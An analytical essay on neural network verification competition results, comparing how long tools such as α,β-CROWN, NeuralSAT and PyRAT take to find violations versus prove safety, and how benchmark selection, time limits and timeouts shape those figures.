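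The set of benchmarks has changed every year. In 2023 α,β-CROWN found 151 violations and 570 proofs on ten benchmarks. In 2026 it found nearly eight times as many violations and three and a half times as many proofs in the main track. Most of the growth in violations came in 2024, when the safeNLP benchmark was added and accounted for 659 of the 993 violations α,β-CROWN found that year.

α,β-CROWN is the best tool for following these totals, because it won every year and took only two penalties in the main track over the four years. The unsat counts of other tools can include many false answers. On safeNLP in 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances and found 647 of them violated, which leaves 433 safe ones. SobolBox nevertheless got points for 795 unsat answers there, so at least 362 of them were false. It took only 21 penalties on that benchmark in the organisers' calculation without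 a tolerance.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results since 2024 for three sets of benchmarks: the main track, both tracks together, and the 12 benchmarks that have been in the main track in all three years.

| Benchmarks counted | Year | Instances | Sat | Unsat | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 2024 | 2,387 | 993 | 1,292 | 102 |
| Main track | 2025 | 2,699 | 1,082 | 1,493 | 124 |
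| Main track | 2026 | 3,373 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 208 |
| Both tracks | 2024 | 2,899 | 1,075 | 1,586 | 238 |
| Both tracks | 2025 | 3,448 | 1,197 | 1,984 | 267 |
| Both tracks | 2026 | 3,618 | 1,336 | 2,073 | 208 |
| The same 12 | 2024 | 2,387 | 993 | 1,292 | 102 |
| The same 12 | 2025 | 2,387 | 957 | 1,306 | 124 |
| The same 12 | 2026 | 2,387 | 963 | 1,331 | 93 |

In the main track, proofs grew by 53% between 2024 and 2026, while violations grew by 19%. Much of the growth in proofs came from moving benchmarks between tracks. Seven benchmarks moved from the extended track to the main track in 2026, including ViT, YOLO and VGGNet16, on which α,β-CROWN found only proofs that year. Across both tracks, proofs grew by 31% and violations by 24% over the two years. From 2025 to 2026, violations grew by 12% and proofs by 4%.

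On the 12 constant benchmarks, α,β-CROWN's results barely changed. It found 30 fewer violations and completed 39 more proofs in 2026 than in 2024. These small differences are hard to interpret because a benchmark can keep its name while its instances change. On Collins RUL, for example, α,β-CROWN solved all 62 instances every year, but the number of violations among them fell from 32 to 23 to 17.

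The second-place tools improved far more on those 12 benchmarks, mainly on proofs. PyRAT came second in 2024 with 890 violations and 870 proofs, NeuralSAT in 2025 with 950 and 1,189, and Vibecheck in 2026 with 964 and 1,319. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of violations found by the second-place tool rose by 8% and the number of proofs by 52%. PyRAT was already within about 10% of α,β-CROWN on violations in 2024, so most of the room for improvement was in proofs.

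## How long each kind of answer takes in the competition

Besides the counts in the last section, Ladner and colleagues report the running time of every tool on every instance it solved in 2026. Speed earns no points, so developers had little reason to shorten runs that already finished within the time limit. We can still use the times to compare how long the same tool took, on the same machine, to prove safety and to find violations.

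### ACAS Xu, instance by instance

On ACAS Xu, three leading tools solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit, so timeouts don't distort their figures. All times below are in seconds.

| Tool | Violations found | Median | Slowest | Proofs | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 47 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 139 | 0.26 | about 1.5 | 12.9 |
| Vibecheck | 47 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 139 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 18.1 |
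| PyRAT | 47 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 139 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 25.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 44 | 0.05 | 17.4 | 139 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 43.0 |

The median proof takes longer than the median violation for all four tools. The ratio is about 1.2 for PyRAT, 3 for Vibecheck, 5 for α,β-CROWN and 230 for NeuralSAT. The tools ran on the same instances, so most of this variation must come from how they organise their work.

The times for the two kinds of answer also overlap. α,β-CROWN took about 0.3 seconds for nearly every violation it found, and it completed at least ten proofs in 0.26 to 0.28 seconds each, as fast as any violation. Most of its other proofs took between 1.4 and 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took 12.9.

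SuperSimple's times help explain the ten quick proofs. Its proofs on ACAS Xu take about 6.5 or 9.6 seconds, which matches the two kinds of bounds it tries in turn, plain linear bounds and then optimised ones. All ten instances are in the 6.5-second group, so plain linear bounds prove them safe without any splitting. A verifier that computes such bounds in a fraction of a second can therefore prove one instance safe as quickly as an attack can find a violation in another.

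### Startup time

Before working on an instance, a verifier has to load its libraries, start the graphics processor and read the network. The organisers measure this overhead by running each tool on trivial networks and taking the shortest time. In 2026 the overhead was 0.9 seconds for nnenum, 1.7 for Vibecheck, 3.2 for NeuralSAT, 5.6 for α,β-CROWN, 7.5 for PyRAT and 10.9 for ACT.

The rules are not quite consistent about how the organisers use the overhead. According to one paragraph, they subtract it from the running time, but according to another, they use it only to adjust the time limits. The printed times evidently exclude it, because NeuralSAT could not otherwise have found two of its violations in 0.01 seconds.

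Subtracting startup time greatly increases the ratio between proof and violation times. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN typically takes 0.3 seconds to find a violation and 1.5 seconds to prove safety, a factor of five. With the 5.6 seconds of startup added back, the times are about 5.9 and 7.1 seconds, a factor of 1.2. Someone checking a single instance would hardly notice that difference, but the corrected times are the right ones for checking thousands of instances in one process, where startup happens only once.

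The correction is also coarse, with one number per tool taken from tiny networks. The printed figures therefore still include the extra time needed to load a large network. Differences of a few hundredths of a second are probably noise.

### Stages of fixed length

SuperSimple always finishes its attack before it computes any bounds. The slowest violation it found on ACAS Xu took 6.1 seconds, and its fastest proof took 6.5. The order of its stages is enough to produce that gap, because even on the easiest safe instance it first runs an attack that can't succeed.

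NeuralSAT has a similar but longer wait. Its fastest proof on ACAS Xu took 11.1 seconds, and more than half of its 139 proofs took 11.5 seconds or less. Startup can't be the cause, since its typical violation took 0.05 seconds. In *NeuralSAT*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) describe two steps the tool may take before its main search. It runs attacks, some based on gradients and some on sampling. On networks with small fully connected ReLU layers, it also tries to solve the whole instance as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They give no time budget for either step, so any explanation of the 11 seconds is an inference.

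An attack that runs for a fixed period seems the better guess. A mixed-integer solver would normally take longer on harder instances, but most of these times differ by a few tenths of a second. NeuralSAT's proofs on Collins RUL also cluster at about 4, 7 and 11 seconds. Its times for violations fit this guess too, since it found 42 of its 44 on ACAS Xu in under two seconds and the other two after 16.8 and 17.4 seconds. Such a gap would appear if the attack either succeeded at once or ran for its full time without success, and the main search then found the violations it missed.

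Other tools also take nearly the same time on many instances. On ACAS Xu, NNV took 17.6 to 18.2 seconds for most proofs and 7.2 to 7.4 seconds for nearly all violations. SobolBox took 65 to 69 seconds for each unsat answer and well under a second for most violations. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN completed more than two dozen proofs in 18.6 to 19.0 seconds each. The CIFAR-100 networks are far larger than those in ACAS Xu, so α,β-CROWN probably spends that time on a fixed number of steps to optimise its bounds.

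When a median falls on a plateau, it reflects a setting in the tool. If NeuralSAT's developers halved the length of the stage before the search, the ratio of 230 would roughly halve, even though the instances would be no easier.

### The search itself

Above the plateaus, run time depends on the instance. Only a handful of Vibecheck's proofs on ACAS Xu took more than six seconds. The hardest safe instance, number 65 in the organisers' list, took α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds, PyRAT 13.1, Vibecheck 18.1, NeuralSAT 43.0 and nnenum 67.0. The other eight tools left it undecided. On instance 73, PyRAT needed 25.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN 3.9, so which proofs are hard depends partly on the tool.

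Some violations also take a long time to find, but slow cases are rarer than among safe instances. Bright, a branch-and-bound verifier from the University of Kent, found 46 violations on ACAS Xu, 44 of them in under 0.4 seconds each and the other two in 35.9 and 48.9 seconds, about as long as a difficult proof takes. Its attack presumably missed those two, and the case-by-case search found them later. Most safe instances, by contrast, need at least some work beyond the quick bounds.

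### Benchmarks where the gap is wider

Vibecheck solved instances of both kinds on each of the five benchmarks below, so comparing its times across them holds the tool constant. The cGAN benchmark tests networks that generate images of a vehicle at a given distance. Times are in seconds.

| Benchmark | Violations found | Median | Slowest | Proofs | Median | Slowest | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
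| Cersyve | 6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 6 | 2.4 | 10.6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 47 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 139 | 3.5 | 18.1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 125 | about 21 | 67.8 | 42 |
| cGAN | 12 | 1.4 | 12.3 | 8 | about 22 | over 100 | 1 |
| Certified training | 11 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 22 | 54 | 363 | 27 |

The five benchmarks differ mostly in how long proofs take. The median time to find a violation is between one and about four seconds on all of them, while the median time to prove safety rises from 2.4 seconds to 54. The ratio of proof time to violation time therefore rises from 2 on cersyve to between 10 and 16 on the last three.

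cGAN has only five inputs, but each of its networks joins an image generator to a second network that judges the image, and the verifier has to carry its bounds through both. α,β-CROWN found ten of the 12 violations there in 0.6 seconds or less and the other two in 1.4 and 2.3 seconds. Its proofs took from about 6 seconds to about two minutes.

The slowest violation α,β-CROWN found on CIFAR-100 took 1.2 seconds, and its fastest proof took about 2.4 seconds. The benchmark's proposers had filtered out the instances that would have given quick proofs.

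On Collins RUL, by contrast, Vibecheck typically proved safety slightly faster than it found violations, in 0.9 seconds against 1.1. α,β-CROWN was still faster on violations, at 0.3 seconds against about 1 second for a proof. Proofs on this benchmark need little or no search, so the gap between the two kinds of answer is small enough for the details of a tool's pipeline to reverse it.

### Solve times on certified training

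The proposer of the Challenging Certified Training benchmark chose its 60 instances partly by how long α,β-CROWN had taken in earlier runs, and that alone makes a wide range of times likely. The six-hour budget averages 360 seconds per instance, but NeuralSAT finished one proof after 531 seconds and α,β-CROWN finished another after 518, so the time limits must differ between instances.

α,β-CROWN proved 27 instances. Its quickest proofs took about two seconds, and besides the one of 518 seconds there were others of 490, 481 and 298. Tools differ even more over proofs here than on ACAS Xu. On three instances from the same network, NeuralSAT took 14 seconds each, α,β-CROWN about 69 and Vibecheck about 240.

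α,β-CROWN found 11 violations, with a median time of 17 seconds and a maximum of 55.7 seconds. At least nine of its proofs took less time than its median violation, so someone who saw only its results might conclude that finding violations and proving safety take about the same time on this benchmark.

SuperSimple found the same 11 violations in a median time of 2.7 seconds, using only PGD and no graphics processor. α,β-CROWN was slower on eight of them. On three of those eight, it took 20.0, 28.7 and 28.8 seconds, while SuperSimple took 1.4, 10.4 and 10.7. On two others, it took 38.6 and 55.7 seconds, while SuperSimple took less than two seconds on each. SuperSimple was slower on the remaining three violations, including one where it took 31.1 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 11.8.

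α,β-CROWN may have computed bounds before it attacked, or its first attack may have failed and a later one succeeded during the search, and the printed times don't show which. Either way, most of these violations were easy to find, and the long times came from how α,β-CROWN scheduled its work. The time of the fastest available attack is a fair estimate of how long a violation takes to find. By that measure, the sat answers here took a few seconds at most, while the fastest proof by any tool took minutes on several instances. For three of those instances, only α,β-CROWN found a proof, after 298, 481 and 518 seconds.

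### How to read a cactus plot

Competition reports usually show running times as a cactus plot. The organisers sort each tool's solved instances by time, fastest first. The horizontal axis counts instances and the vertical axis gives seconds, usually on a logarithmic scale. A point at (500, 10) means that the tool solved 500 instances in ten seconds or less each. Faster tools have lower curves, and tools that solved more instances have curves that reach further right.

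Each curve orders its instances separately, so the 20th point on one curve and the 20th on another are usually different instances, and the plot can't show which tool was faster on a given problem. For example, on the *NeuralSAT* project page, Duong, Li and colleagues (2024) compared versions of the tool on hard instances with a limit of 900 seconds and left the timeouts off the plot. A version with two optimisations solved 38 instances. Adding restarts, in which the tool abandons an unpromising search and begins again, raised this to 48, but the first 23 points of the new curve were higher than those of the old one. Restarts made the tool repeat some work on the easier instances but helped it on the harder ones.

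The plots in the VNN-COMP reports pool sat answers (violations) and unsat answers (proofs) without marking which is which. This hides a pattern in Vibecheck's times on ACAS Xu. When the times are sorted, the first 43 lie between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, and all of them are for violations. A few proofs follow at 1.6 to 1.7 seconds, on instances that need little more than the first bounds. The times then jump to 3.05 seconds and climb slowly to 18.1. Nearly all of these are for proofs, with the last four violations scattered among them.

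With 24 benchmarks in one plot, even the steps disappear. SafeNLP alone accounts for 1,080 of the 3,164 points on α,β-CROWN's curve for the main track, and quick proofs from one benchmark appear next to slow violations from another. The right-hand end of a pooled curve can also mislead. PyRAT's curve ends further right than NeuralSAT's because PyRAT has 95 more violations, although NeuralSAT has 53 more proofs. Separate curves for each tool's violations and proofs would show both differences, and the organisers' data are sufficient to draw them.

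### What a timeout does to the average

A cactus plot also leaves out the instances a tool did not solve, as does any average over solved instances. If a tool runs for 100 seconds without an answer, its solve time on that instance is censored, meaning we know only that it exceeds 100 seconds. Dropping censored values lowers the average because they are the slow ones.

PyRAT's results on CIFAR-100, where every instance has a limit of 100 seconds, show how large the effect can be. PyRAT proved 88 instances safe and α,β-CROWN proved 127, so at least 39 of the instances PyRAT left undecided are safe. Neither tool decided another 40, which may be safe or violated. The table gives PyRAT's median and mean proof time with each group of undecided instances added, counted as 100 seconds each.

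| Instances counted | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those PyRAT proved | 88 | about 9 s | about 15 s |
| Those α,β-CROWN proved | 127 | about 16 s | about 41 s |
| All without a known violation | 167 | about 1 minute | about 55 s |

Including the 39 instances known to be safe nearly doubles the median, and the median is more than six times as high if all the others are safe too. The mean is still only a lower limit, because it counts each timeout as a proof found at 100 seconds. The median is more reliable because, as long as fewer than half the instances are undecided, it depends only on their taking longer than the solved ones, not on how much longer.

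The instances PyRAT left undecided would probably take far more than 100 seconds. PyRAT found only about seven of its 88 proofs in the second half of the allowed time, so doubling the limit from 50 seconds to 100 added less than a tenth more proofs. If many undecided instances needed only slightly more time, PyRAT should still have been finding proofs steadily near the limit.

Counting unsolved instances at the time limit hardly changes the median time to find violations. PyRAT found 31 of the 33 known violations on CIFAR-100, with a median of 2.1 seconds, and the median stays the same when the two it missed are counted at the limit. The correction therefore widens the measured gap between proofs and violations from a factor of about 4 to about 8 on the instances whose answers are known.

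Censoring has a larger effect on the certified-training benchmark. Vibecheck's median time is 54 seconds over the 22 instances it proved safe and about 75 seconds over the 27 that α,β-CROWN proved safe. Over all 48 instances without a known violation, Vibecheck's median is unknown but above the time limit, because it left 26 of them undecided.

Leaving out the timeouts can also make a weaker tool look faster. PyRAT's median proof on the same benchmark took 31 seconds, compared with 54 for Vibecheck, but PyRAT proved only six instances. On those six, Vibecheck's median was 14 seconds. Its overall median is higher because it also proved 16 harder instances that PyRAT did not finish.

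## How the choice of instances shapes the gap

Proofs on the certified-training benchmark take minutes partly because its proposer picked instances on which α,β-CROWN had been slow. Most benchmarks involve some choice of this kind. Proposers decide which networks and inputs to use, which instances to leave out, and how long a tool may run. These choices largely determine how many violations and proofs the competition can report, and they can make either finding violations or proving safety look slower.

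### One pool of instances, filtered four ways

In an invented pool of 1,000 robustness instances, 300 are violated and 700 are safe. PGD finds 290 of the violations in one second each, and the other 10 each need a 50-second search. Plain linear bounds prove 500 of the safe instances in one second each. The search proves another 140 in 50 seconds each, and the last 60 are still undecided at the 100-second limit.

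A benchmark proposer can use the whole pool or remove the instances that a quick method settles. The table shows how the same verifier would score in each case. The medians for safe instances include the undecided ones.

| Instances kept | Violated | Median time | Safe | Median time | Undecided, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 300 | 1 s | 700 | 1 s | 6% |
| Without the quick proofs | 300 | 1 s | 200 | 50 s | 12% |
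| Without the violations PGD finds | 10 | 50 s | 700 | 1 s | 8% |
| Without either | 10 | 50 s | 200 | 50 s | 29% |

The median times for proofs and violations are equal across the whole pool. Proofs look 50 times slower than violations if the quick proofs are removed, and 50 times faster if the easy violations are removed instead. Removing both makes the medians equal again, but nearly a third of the remaining instances are then undecided, although none of them has become harder.

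### What the proposers kept and dropped

The CIFAR-100 benchmark follows the second row, leaving out the images that plain linear bounds can prove safe. According to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the α,β-CROWN team kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the instances, because these images might expose unsound tools. α,β-CROWN found violations in 16.5% of the instances, close to that share. The 2022 edition had left out every image for which PGD could find an adversarial example.

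The team selected the safe instances for difficulty but did not do the same for the violated ones. This helps to explain why Vibecheck's median time to prove safety was ten times its median time to find a violation. The TinyImageNet instances went through a similar filter. SuperSimple proved none of them safe, as on CIFAR-100, but found 35 violations, compared with α,β-CROWN's 38.

The ViT benchmark fits the last row of the table. The same team removed images that PGD could break in 100 steps from any of 1,000 starting points, as well as images that simple linear bounds could prove safe. It then drew 100 of the remaining images for each of the two networks. Because ViT has no known violations, there are no violation times to compare with its proof times.

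The proposers of ml4acopf, the power grid benchmark, changed the properties to be verified instead of deleting instances. They adjusted how far the electrical loads may vary and how large an error counts as a violation until a simple PGD attack found no violations. This can turn a violated instance into a safe one, so it can add proofs as well as remove easy violations. α,β-CROWN still found six violations and proved 62 instances safe, and SobolBox found three violations by sampling and optimising, so surviving one simple attack is weak evidence of safety.

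TLLVerifyBench tests networks that have a lattice structure and a single output. For each instance, its generator draws a random number and randomly chooses whether outputs of at least or at most that number count as violations. The number falls inside the network's output range about half the time, and then a counterexample exists in either direction. Otherwise, every input is a counterexample in one direction and none is in the other. About three quarters of the instances should therefore be violated, and the proposer describes the scheme as biased towards violations. Yet the five tools that solved all 32 instances in 2026 agreed on 12 violations and 20 proofs. If each instance had exactly a three-in-four chance of being violated, a set of 32 would have 12 or fewer violations about once in 100,000 times, so the generator probably doesn't work quite as described.

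The safeNLP proposers sampled their instances at random, without filtering by difficulty. They took sentences sent to chatbots, generated rewordings with the same meaning, and turned each version into a list of 30 numbers. They defined the allowed inputs as the smallest box around all versions of a sentence, and the network must give every point in the box the same label. Of the 1,080 boxes they sampled, 61% were violated. That share can't be taken as typical of language networks, because a box contains many points that match no actual sentence, and a looser way of building boxes would probably produce more violations.

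The safeNLP benchmark alone shifts the ratio of proofs to violations for the whole main track. α,β-CROWN has 1.7 proofs for every violation with safeNLP and 3.0 without it. Sometimes a benchmark's proposer chooses the ratio explicitly. For SAT ReLU, the proposer turned logic formulas into 50 violated and 50 safe instances.

### 60,000 properties without a filter

Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the certified-training benchmark, first ran α,β-CROWN on every test image for six image classifiers. This gave 10,000 properties per network and 60,000 in all, each with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The verifier timed out on 2,994 properties, or 4.99%.

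Ladner and colleagues give the share of images each network classified correctly, the share α,β-CROWN proved safe and the number of timeouts. In the table below, violations are the correctly classified images that were neither proved safe nor timed out. The fractions are the largest allowed pixel change.

| Network | Correctly classified | Proved safe | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
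| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard | 8,354 | 6,604 | 1,092 | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 8,537 | 6,028 | 1,076 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard | 5,719 | 3,549 | 2,036 | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 5,774 | 3,460 | 2,182 | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, standard | 4,121 | 2,781 | 1,104 | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 4,189 | 2,835 | 953 | 401 |
| All six | 36,694 | 25,257 | 8,443 | 2,994 |

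Among correctly classified images, α,β-CROWN found three proofs for every violation. This ratio excludes the other 23,306 images, which the networks misclassified without any perturbation. Each of those images is its own counterexample, and counting them raises the number of violations to 31,749, more than the number of proofs.

The timeout rate ranges from 1.3% to 14.3% across the six networks. Widening the first CIFAR-10 network raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points but more than doubled its timeouts. The six networks are also not typical, because they were trained to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN would probably prove far fewer images safe on ordinary networks.

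Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for this kind of training. At a 5% timeout rate, 2,994 timeouts of 1,000 seconds each add up to almost 35 days of machine time.

To build the competition benchmark, Kaulen sorted each network's properties by how long α,β-CROWN had taken. From each network he drew two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. Timeouts made up 5% of the pool but 30% of the benchmark. The sample also gives all six networks equal weight, so each timeout drawn from the wide 2/255 network represents about 478 in the pool, while each one from the wide 8/255 network represents 44.

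In the competition, α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 instances (37%) undecided, compared with 5% in the full run. The sampling accounts for most of the difference. The shorter time limits account for some of the rest, because α,β-CROWN had solved at least four of the undecided instances within 1,000 seconds.

### Time limits and votes

Proposers set the time limit for each instance, but the rules cap the total for a benchmark at six hours, so a proposer must choose between many instances with short limits and a few with long ones. SafeNLP has 1,080 instances with limits of 20 seconds each, and VGGNet16 has 18 with limits averaging 20 minutes. Both add up to six hours. The organisers evidently do not enforce the cap strictly, since the limits add up to 11.5 hours for ml4acopf and 15 hours for LinearizeNN, a benchmark on an aircraft taxiing controller.

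Short time limits mostly prevent verifiers from proving safety, not from finding violations. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, the times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition allows 116 seconds per ACAS Xu instance, which is six hours divided by 186 instances. The CORA team set low limits for its benchmark, averaging 30 seconds, to reward fast verification. On that benchmark, α,β-CROWN left more instances undecided than it proved safe.

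Tool developers vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and Brix and colleagues describe the first such vote, in 2024. Developers have a reason to favour benchmarks that their tools can read and solve, though the reports don't show how anyone voted. The outcome affects the totals, since the three extended-track benchmarks with only violated instances would have added 106 violations to α,β-CROWN's count in the 2026 main track.

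People with a tool in the 2026 competition also proposed 13 of the 24 main-track benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of these, one with outside collaborators. The team filters out instances that its own basic bounding method can prove, so those that remain are hard for linear bounds, though not necessarily for other methods.

### Rewriting a network to make proofs harder

ReluSplitter makes an instance harder without changing its answer. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, start from a ReLU whose sign is already settled, so that a verifier never needs to split on it. In their example the unit computes max(x₁ + x₂ + 1, 0), with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. Its input lies between 3 and 7, so the unit is always on. They pick a number inside that range, 4.5, and replace the unit with three others:

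p = max(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, 0), q = max(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5, 0), and r = max(p − q + 4.5, 0).

If x₁ + x₂ is 5, then p = 1.5, q = 0 and r = 6, the same as the original unit. If the sum is 3, then p = 0, q = 0.5 and r = 4, again the same. But the inputs to p and q can now be positive or negative, so the verifier has two more undecided ReLUs. In the whole example the number rises from two to four, and the ceiling on the number of cases from 4 to 16. (The true number grows less, because p is on exactly when q is off.)

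The rewritten network computes the same function as the original, so every counterexample to the original still works, and an attack that follows the slope of the output should do about as well as before. The rewriting mainly makes proofs harder. This fits the 2026 results on the ReluSplitter benchmark, where SuperSimple found every known violation but completed fewer than a third of the proofs. The benchmark mixes rewritten instances with their originals, so it is unclear how many of the missed proofs are due to the rewriting.

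Li and Nguyen tested the method on instances from four older competition benchmarks. For comparison, they made equally large copies with no additional undecided ReLUs. On a set of digit classifiers, α,β-CROWN took on average 12.6 times as long on the rewritten instances as on the originals, and about 150 times as long in the worst case. The median instance took only 10% longer, because startup takes up most of the time on easy ones. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN did not slow down. On two sets of image classifiers, 55 rewritten instances timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Raising the time limit tenfold, to 20 minutes, settled only seven of them.

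Li and Nguyen built ReluSplitter because they think many benchmarks are now either so easy that every verifier solves them or so hard that none does. They repeated this argument in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, when they proposed ReluSplitter for the competition. Their evidence is thin. They cite an earlier competition report, and all four of their verifiers solved the original digit instances, but they had kept only instances that could be solved quickly.

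The 2026 results support the first half of the claim better than the second. α,β-CROWN solved every instance on 13 of the 24 main-track benchmarks, and nine tools solved every instance of LinearizeNN. ReluSplitter is one of the 13, and Vibecheck also solved all of its instances. Every benchmark had instances that at least one tool could solve. Many of the instances that α,β-CROWN left undecided come from ViT and CIFAR-100, where the filters had removed the easy proofs.

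Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, object that ReluSplitter varies only one source of difficulty and takes its answers from the original benchmark. The correct answer for a rewritten instance is therefore unknown whenever the original's is. They instead build networks that they can prove safe by hand, with settings that control how hard the proof is for a verifier.

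One of Troxell and colleagues' designs adds up many differences of the form max(s + 1, 0) − max(s, 0), which are never negative. But if s runs from −2 to 2, a verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets 0 to 3 for the first and 0 to 2 for the second, so its lower bound on the difference is −2. They concentrate on safe instances because PGD often finds violations quickly. Their benchmark can therefore show how proofs slow down as one kind of difficulty grows, but it has no violated instances for comparison.

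## What solver experiments outside the competition measure

Engineers who need to check a network choose instances for different reasons than competition proposers do, and they can often wait longer for an answer. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) allowed up to four hours per instance to check a wildfire detector, and they report separate mean times for finding violations and proving safety.

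### One wildfire detector, two rules

The detector works on infrared images taken from an aircraft. One network picks out suspicious patches. A second network, with 92,481 parameters, compares each patch with an earlier frame and scores it, and the system raises an alarm if the score is high enough. Refaeli and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to check the second network on 2,011 background images.

Their monotonicity rule requires that a fire's score not drop when its signal gets stronger. An extra layer they add in front of the network turns a single number, the signal strength, into a complete image, so each instance has only one input, which ranges from 1 to 2.

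Their blur rule covers differences between sensors, which smear a distant fire over neighbouring pixels in slightly different ways. The score must stay above the alarm threshold for every position, blur width and strength within set limits, so a counterexample is a fire that the system would miss. These instances have four inputs, and a small extra network turns them into a patch of 5 by 5 pixels.

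| Rule | Violated | Mean time | Safe | Mean time | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 877 | 212 s | 1,134 | 237 s | 0 |
| Blur | 212 | 43.5 s | 548 | 8,014 s | 1,251 |

With the same detector and the same verifier, proving safety took 12% longer than finding a violation under the monotonicity rule and 184 times as long under the blur rule. The violated monotonicity instances took three and a half minutes on average, a long time for a question about a single number. Most of that time probably went on steps that every run must complete, similar to the fixed stages of the competition tools. The monotonicity runs had one processor core each and the blur runs had a graphics processor, so times in the two rows are not directly comparable.

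Refaeli and colleagues also give a mean of 2,188 seconds for all blur instances. If this covered only the solved ones, there could have been only about 78 proofs, but their table lists 548. The figure comes out right if one adds up the times of the solved instances and divides by all 2,011, which amounts to counting every timeout as zero seconds. (Their description of the set-up mentions 1,698 blur instances, but the results add up to 2,011.) The mean depends heavily on this choice:

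| Treatment of the 1,251 timeouts | Mean time |
|---|---|
| Counted as 0 seconds, as published | 2,188 s |
| Left out | 5,791 s |
| Counted as 4 hours each | 11,146 s |

The factor of 184 is uncertain for the same reason. If all the undecided instances are safe, the mean time for a proof is at least 12,455 seconds. If they are all violated, the mean time for a violation is at least 12,319 seconds, longer than the mean for the 548 proofs. I expect most of the undecided instances are safe, because the verifier evidently stopped finding violations long before time ran out. The 212 it found took only 2.6 hours in total, less than the limit for a single instance. But from the results alone, the share of safe blur instances could be anywhere from 27% to 89%.

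### How the radius sets the difficulty

In experiments on local robustness, researchers control the difficulty by choosing the radius, the largest amount by which any input may change. For example, the toy network of Bunel and colleagues computes y = −|x₁ + x₂|. If both inputs range from −r to r, the lowest possible output is −2r. The rule y > −5 therefore holds for every radius below 2.5, and a corner of the input box breaks it at any radius of 2.5 or more.

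Interval bounds without splitting give a lower limit of −4r, so they prove the rule only for radii below 1.25. An attack that moves to the corner finds a violation immediately for radii of 2.5 or more. Only radii between these values need a split. Linear bounds give the exact limit here, −2r, so no radius needs a split, but they are rarely exact on larger networks.

Both proving the rule and finding a violation take more work as the radius gets closer to the boundary between safe and violated cases. At a radius of 1 the lowest output is −2, so a bound can be off by almost 3 and still prove the rule. At 2.4 it must be off by less than 0.2. On the violated side, a quarter of the box breaks the rule at a radius of 5, but only about 0.15% does at 2.6, so a random search would need far more tries to find a violation.

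Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked for this band when testing Oliva. For each image they started with a radius of 8/255. If the baseline verifier settled the instance without splitting, they halved the remaining range and tried a smaller radius after a violation or a larger one after a proof. They kept the first radius that required a split. On the toy network with interval bounds and a range from 0 to 16, the same procedure would reject 8 and 4 as violated and keep 2. More than half of their 690 instances produced search trees with 50 to 1,000 cases. Their speed-ups therefore apply to the hard band and are weak evidence for users whose radii fall elsewhere.

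The same radius can fall on different sides of the boundary for different networks. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images per classifier and a time limit of one hour per instance. The table shows results for the three GPU-based tools on ReLU networks at a radius of 0.012, about three of the 255 brightness steps. An instance counts as solved if at least one tool solved it.

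| Dataset | Instances | Violated | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2,500 | 128 | 2,180 | 192 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 2,500 | 2,262 | 102 | 136 |

All three tools solved 1,048 of the CIFAR-10 instances, and all of those were violations. An experiment on these networks would mostly test how well a verifier finds violations, while one on the MNIST networks would mostly test how well it proves safety.

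The counts of safe instances may be slightly too high because some of the tools return no counterexample by default, and König treated their answers as unsat. On the same MNIST instances, the five tools that run on ordinary processors solved 395 fewer instances than the three faster tools but reported 41 more violations (169 versus 128).

Some violations also do not depend on the radius. On one CIFAR-10 network with a different type of layer, the tool MN-BaB found 64 violations among 100 instances in an average of 0.008 seconds. It solved 576 instances over the nine radii that König tried, exactly nine times 64. The most likely explanation is that the network misclassifies those 64 images even when they are unaltered.

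Other experiments search for an image's robustness radius, the largest radius within which the network gives every input the same label. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) tries to speed up the usual method, a binary search that calls the verifier once per radius. Each call halves the interval that contains the robustness radius, so later calls test radii closer to it, where both proofs and violations are hardest to find. If a call times out, it doesn't show which half to keep.

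The speed-up comes from reusing results from a larger radius at a smaller one. Suppose the verifier has shown that no violation at radius 4 has a certain ReLU switched off. Every input allowed at radius 3 is also allowed at radius 4, so at radius 3 the verifier can skip the case where that ReLU is off. It can't reuse results from a smaller radius at a larger one in this way, because the larger radius adds inputs that it has not checked.

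### Changing the order of the search

Changing the order in which a verifier examines cases can shorten the search for a violation but not a proof, because a proof has to close every case. A proof that ends with n closed cases takes n − 1 splits and 2n − 1 bound calculations in any order. Only different bounds or different splits can lower these counts.

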